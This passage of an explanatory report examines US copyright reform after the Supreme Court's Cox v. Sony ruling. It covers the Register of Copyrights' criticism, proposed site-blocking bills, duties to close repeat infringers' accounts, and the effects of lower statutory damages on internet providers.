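### The Register's criticism and Bercu's reply

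The most prominent official critic of the ruling is Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, who runs the US Copyright Office and advises Congress on copyright. Nine days after the decision, she said at Stanford Law School that the justices had discarded decades of law on secondary liability "so quickly and with so little analysis" that it was "shocking". Bloomberg Government's *Copyright Head Chides Supreme Court’s ‘Shocking’ Cox Opinion* (2026) reports that she also faulted them for not grappling with Congress's intention to keep secondary liability.

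Perlmutter was milder before a Senate subcommittee on May 12. Senator Mazie Hirono asked whether Cox had changed the balance Congress struck in the DMCA. Donaldson's *Can Congress Fill the Cox v. Sony-Sized Hole in Copyright Law?* (2026) reports that Perlmutter said the ruling had left "a bit of a hole in the law" where contributory infringement used to be possible. Complete Music Update's *This may be the "moment" to rewrite copyright law* (2026) adds that she thought the ruling had "altered the incentives" for providers to curb infringement. She suggested that Congress might write contributory infringement into the Copyright Act, or let courts order providers to block pirate sites without finding the providers at fault.

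In June, Josh Bercu (2026) responded in *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony*, an article on the news site IPWatchdog, that the decision "did not bless piracy", gut copyright law, or direct internet providers to ignore infringement.

Bercu is right on all three points. People who share music without permission are still liable, so are providers that encourage them, and the Court did not tell providers to ignore infringement. But it did remove the main penalty for ignoring it, which is consistent with what Perlmutter said about incentives. Even the government's lawyer, who supported Cox, had conceded that providers would have little economic incentive to act against it.

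Perlmutter's argument about what Congress intended is weaker, because Congress never specified whether knowingly serving an infringer was enough for liability. The ruling therefore left a "hole" only if providers ought to be liable for that, a policy question Congress would have to answer.

### What a true duty would need

To turn a safe-harbor condition into a duty, Congress would have to specify an act that providers must perform, give someone the right to enforce it, and attach a sanction for not doing so. The subpoena rule in section 512(h) has all three elements, but the repeat-infringer condition only describes an act.

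The DMCA's condition for safe harbor is easy to mistake for a duty. Even Cox's lawyer, Rosenkranz, told the justices that the DMCA "does purport to require termination" before explaining that he meant the safe harbor. He also quoted the 2023 Twitter decision, in which the Court found "no duty that would require communication-providing services to terminate customers" after discovering illegal use. Cox argued in its main brief that only Congress could create such a duty.

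The reforms under discussion differ in how many of these elements they supply.

| Reform | What a provider must do | Who could enforce it | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statutory standard for secondary liability | Avoid whatever Congress defines as contributing to infringement | Copyright owners | Damages and court orders |
| A free-standing duty to close accounts | Disconnect repeat infringers | Whoever Congress chose, such as copyright owners or an agency | Whatever penalty Congress set |
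| Court-ordered site blocking | Block a particular foreign site | A copyright owner who has obtained an order | Contempt of court |
| Lower statutory damages | Nothing new | Nobody | None, and existing awards would shrink |

### Writing the liability rule into the statute

The Congressional Research Service notes that the Patent Act already defines secondary liability and that Congress could do the same for copyright. A new law might define "materially contributing" to infringement, set the level of knowledge or intent required, or list the kinds of evidence that can prove intent.

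Perlmutter's phrase, "codifying the doctrine of contributory infringement", doesn't specify which version Congress would codify. Codifying the majority's rule would leave the law as it is. Under the Gershwin test, a provider that knowingly served infringers could again owe damages, so the safe harbor for access providers would immediately regain most of its value. It would regain much less under Sotomayor's approach, because a provider would usually be liable only if it knew which person was infringing.

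None of these versions would make the safe harbor's conditions mandatory. At most, Congress would restore the financial pressure providers faced before March 2026.

Complete Music Update expects technology companies to fight any such bill and doubts that President Trump would support it. Research libraries would probably oppose it too, according to the Association of Research Libraries' *US Copyright Register Perlmutter Addresses Law and Policy Issues During Oversight Hearing* (2026). Libraries had supported Cox in the Supreme Court.

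In her written testimony, *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter* (Perlmutter, 2026), Perlmutter named five changes as ready for legislation, including site blocking but not a new standard for contributory liability. She said the copyright bills then before the Senate mostly concerned AI, digital content and access.

### Requiring providers to close accounts

Congress could instead require providers to close repeat infringers' accounts, whether or not they want a safe harbor. The Congressional Research Service mentions making the DMCA's requirements mandatory "in some cases". Such a requirement would be a true duty, and it would answer Sotomayor's complaint most directly.

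Congress could not turn the present safe-harbor condition into a duty simply by adding a fine, however. Undefined terms such as "repeat infringer" are tolerable in an optional defense, because a provider that dislikes the uncertainty can do without the defense, but they would be much harder to justify in a rule that every provider had to obey.

Congress would also have to decide what counts as proof. If notices were enough, the duty would fall first on the accounts that receive the most. Rosenkranz said that these included 15 regional internet providers, 10 universities and 9 hotels. The record companies accepted that such customers might need different treatment. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sony to Supreme Court*, they wrote that there would have been no case if Cox had merely used "a more graduated approach toward institutions that provide critical services". Requiring a court judgment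 against the subscriber would protect these customers, but copyright owners would have to sue people one at a time, which they had hoped to avoid by suing Cox.

A modest penalty could be enough. Suppose a provider earns $600 a year from a customer, and Congress sets a fine of $1,000 for each year the provider keeps an account it should have closed. If enforcement were certain, the provider would lose $400 a year by keeping the customer. If it expected to be caught only half the time, the expected fine would be $500, and keeping the customer would still be profitable. A fine just over $1,200 would remove that profit, and it would still be far less than the $7,500 minimum the provider would have faced under the old rule over ten songs.

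### Court-ordered site blocking

Congress has shown more interest in site blocking. Lawmakers had mostly avoided the subject since 2012, when they shelved the Stop Online Piracy Act after widespread protests. Van der Sar's *Rep. Issa Files Competing U.S. Pirate Site Blocking Bill* dates the revival to January 2025, when Representative Zoe Lofgren introduced a blocking bill. Senators followed that summer with the Block BEARD Act. Both proposals predate the Cox ruling.

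House members introduced two newer bills within ten days of each other in September 2026. Representative Darrell Issa introduced the American Copyright Protection Act (ACPA), H.R. 10364. On September 24, Lofgren and Representative Ben Cline introduced the DEFEND IP Act, H.R. 10575, which merges Lofgren's earlier bill with Block BEARD and has sponsors from both parties in the Senate. Neither had become law by early December. If they don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, they will lapse and their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

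Under Issa's bill, a copyright owner would first ask a federal court to declare a website a foreign piracy site, and could then seek an order requiring particular companies to block it. Those companies could include virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a customer's traffic through another server and can make it appear to come from another country. Van der Sar notes in *U.S. Site Blocking Bill Adds VPNs to the List of Blocking Intermediaries* that the bill does not explain how a VPN should block access "from the United States".

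The table draws on Van der Sar's *Two U.S. Site-Blocking Bills Compete Over VPN Rules and ISP Liability*. DNS resolvers turn a website's name into a numerical address.

| | ACPA | DEFEND IP Act |
|---|---|---|
| Broadband companies covered | Those with at least 100,000 monthly users or subscribers | Those with at least 50,000 subscribers |
| DNS resolvers | Covered, with the same minimum | Only public ones with more than $100 million in annual revenue |
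| VPNs | Covered, with the same minimum | Excluded if that is all the company provides |
| Lawful use that protects a site | More than a "limited" commercially significant use | Any commercially significant use |
| Shield from damages for internet providers | Yes | No |
| Provider's costs | Court must order repayment but may reduce it | Court may order repayment |
| Compensation for blocking too much | Up to $250,000, if the copyright owner made the error | None |

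A site can also qualify under either bill because of how its owners designed or marketed it, even if it has lawful uses.

Both bills would create a true duty, because a company that received an order would have to obey it. But that duty would differ from the one the record companies wanted the courts to recognize. An order might block a foreign site where Cox's customers found pirated files, but it would not require Cox to warn or disconnect anyone, and it would not stop customers who found the files elsewhere.

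Unlike injunctions under current law, blocking orders would not require a valid claim against the access provider. Perlmutter supports them, without making the provider liable for damages. She wants them limited to foreign sites devoted mainly to infringement, with clear statutory thresholds and a judge to balance the interests involved. In her testimony, she cites a 2023 letter to senators in which her office concluded from publicly available information that such orders reduce infringement "when applied appropriately".

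A badly designed order can block far more than its target because many unrelated websites can share one numerical address. The Capitol Forum's *Site Blocking Would Break More Than Piracy* cites a study of Spain, where courts ordered providers to block addresses linked to pirate streams of soccer matches. Blocking fewer than 20 addresses for an hour reportedly knocked more than 500,000 sites offline. Under the DEFEND IP Act, providers could choose the least intrusive way to comply, according to Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren's *Lofgren, Cline, Tillis, Coons, Blackburn, and Schiff Lead Bipartisan Bill* (2026). A careful provider might then avoid blocking shared addresses, but the bill offers nothing to a business that loses sales because a provider blocked one.

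The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes both bills. Its writer Mullin (2026) argues in *Congress Has Another Site-Blocking Bill, And This One Targets VPNs* that site blocking would undermine basic internet infrastructure.

The protection from damages in Issa's bill could affect section 512 more than the blocking orders would. If it covers claims over customers' infringement generally, not just claims that arise from blocking a site, access providers would no longer need the existing safe harbor to protect them from vicarious liability, and Congress would have done more than the Supreme Court to make that safe harbor unnecessary.

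### Lower statutory damages

Corwin thinks any new law should address statutory damages first. He contrasts the 99 cents it costs to download a song with the maximum award of $150,000, which he wrongly describes as applying to each copy rather than each work. Cox made a similar comparison after the 2019 verdict in its *Cox Response to Copyright Case*, objecting to paying nearly $100,000 for a song that anyone could buy for a dollar.

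A cut in damages alone would require nothing of providers and would weaken their remaining incentive to qualify for the safe harbor. It makes more sense if Congress also restores liability for knowingly serving infringers. Providers would then have a reason to act but would not face a billion-dollar verdict.

The size of the award per work would strongly affect whether a provider closes an account. In the earlier example, the subscriber pays $600 a year and shares ten works. If the provider had a 50% chance of being held liable, an award of $120 per work would make it indifferent between keeping the account and closing it. At that rate, the award for the 10,017 works in the Cox case would be about $1.2 million. Below $60 per work, the provider would keep the subscriber even if it were certain to lose. For a subscriber who shared 100 works, that threshold would be $6 per work.

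Applying the same cut to hosts could undermine notice and takedown. The advertising-funded video site in the earlier example spent $10,000 on handling notices for 200 films and had a 20% chance of being held liable without the safe harbor. With awards of $120 per film, its expected damages would be $4,800, so it would save money by ignoring the notices. Congress could avoid this by lowering awards only for access providers.
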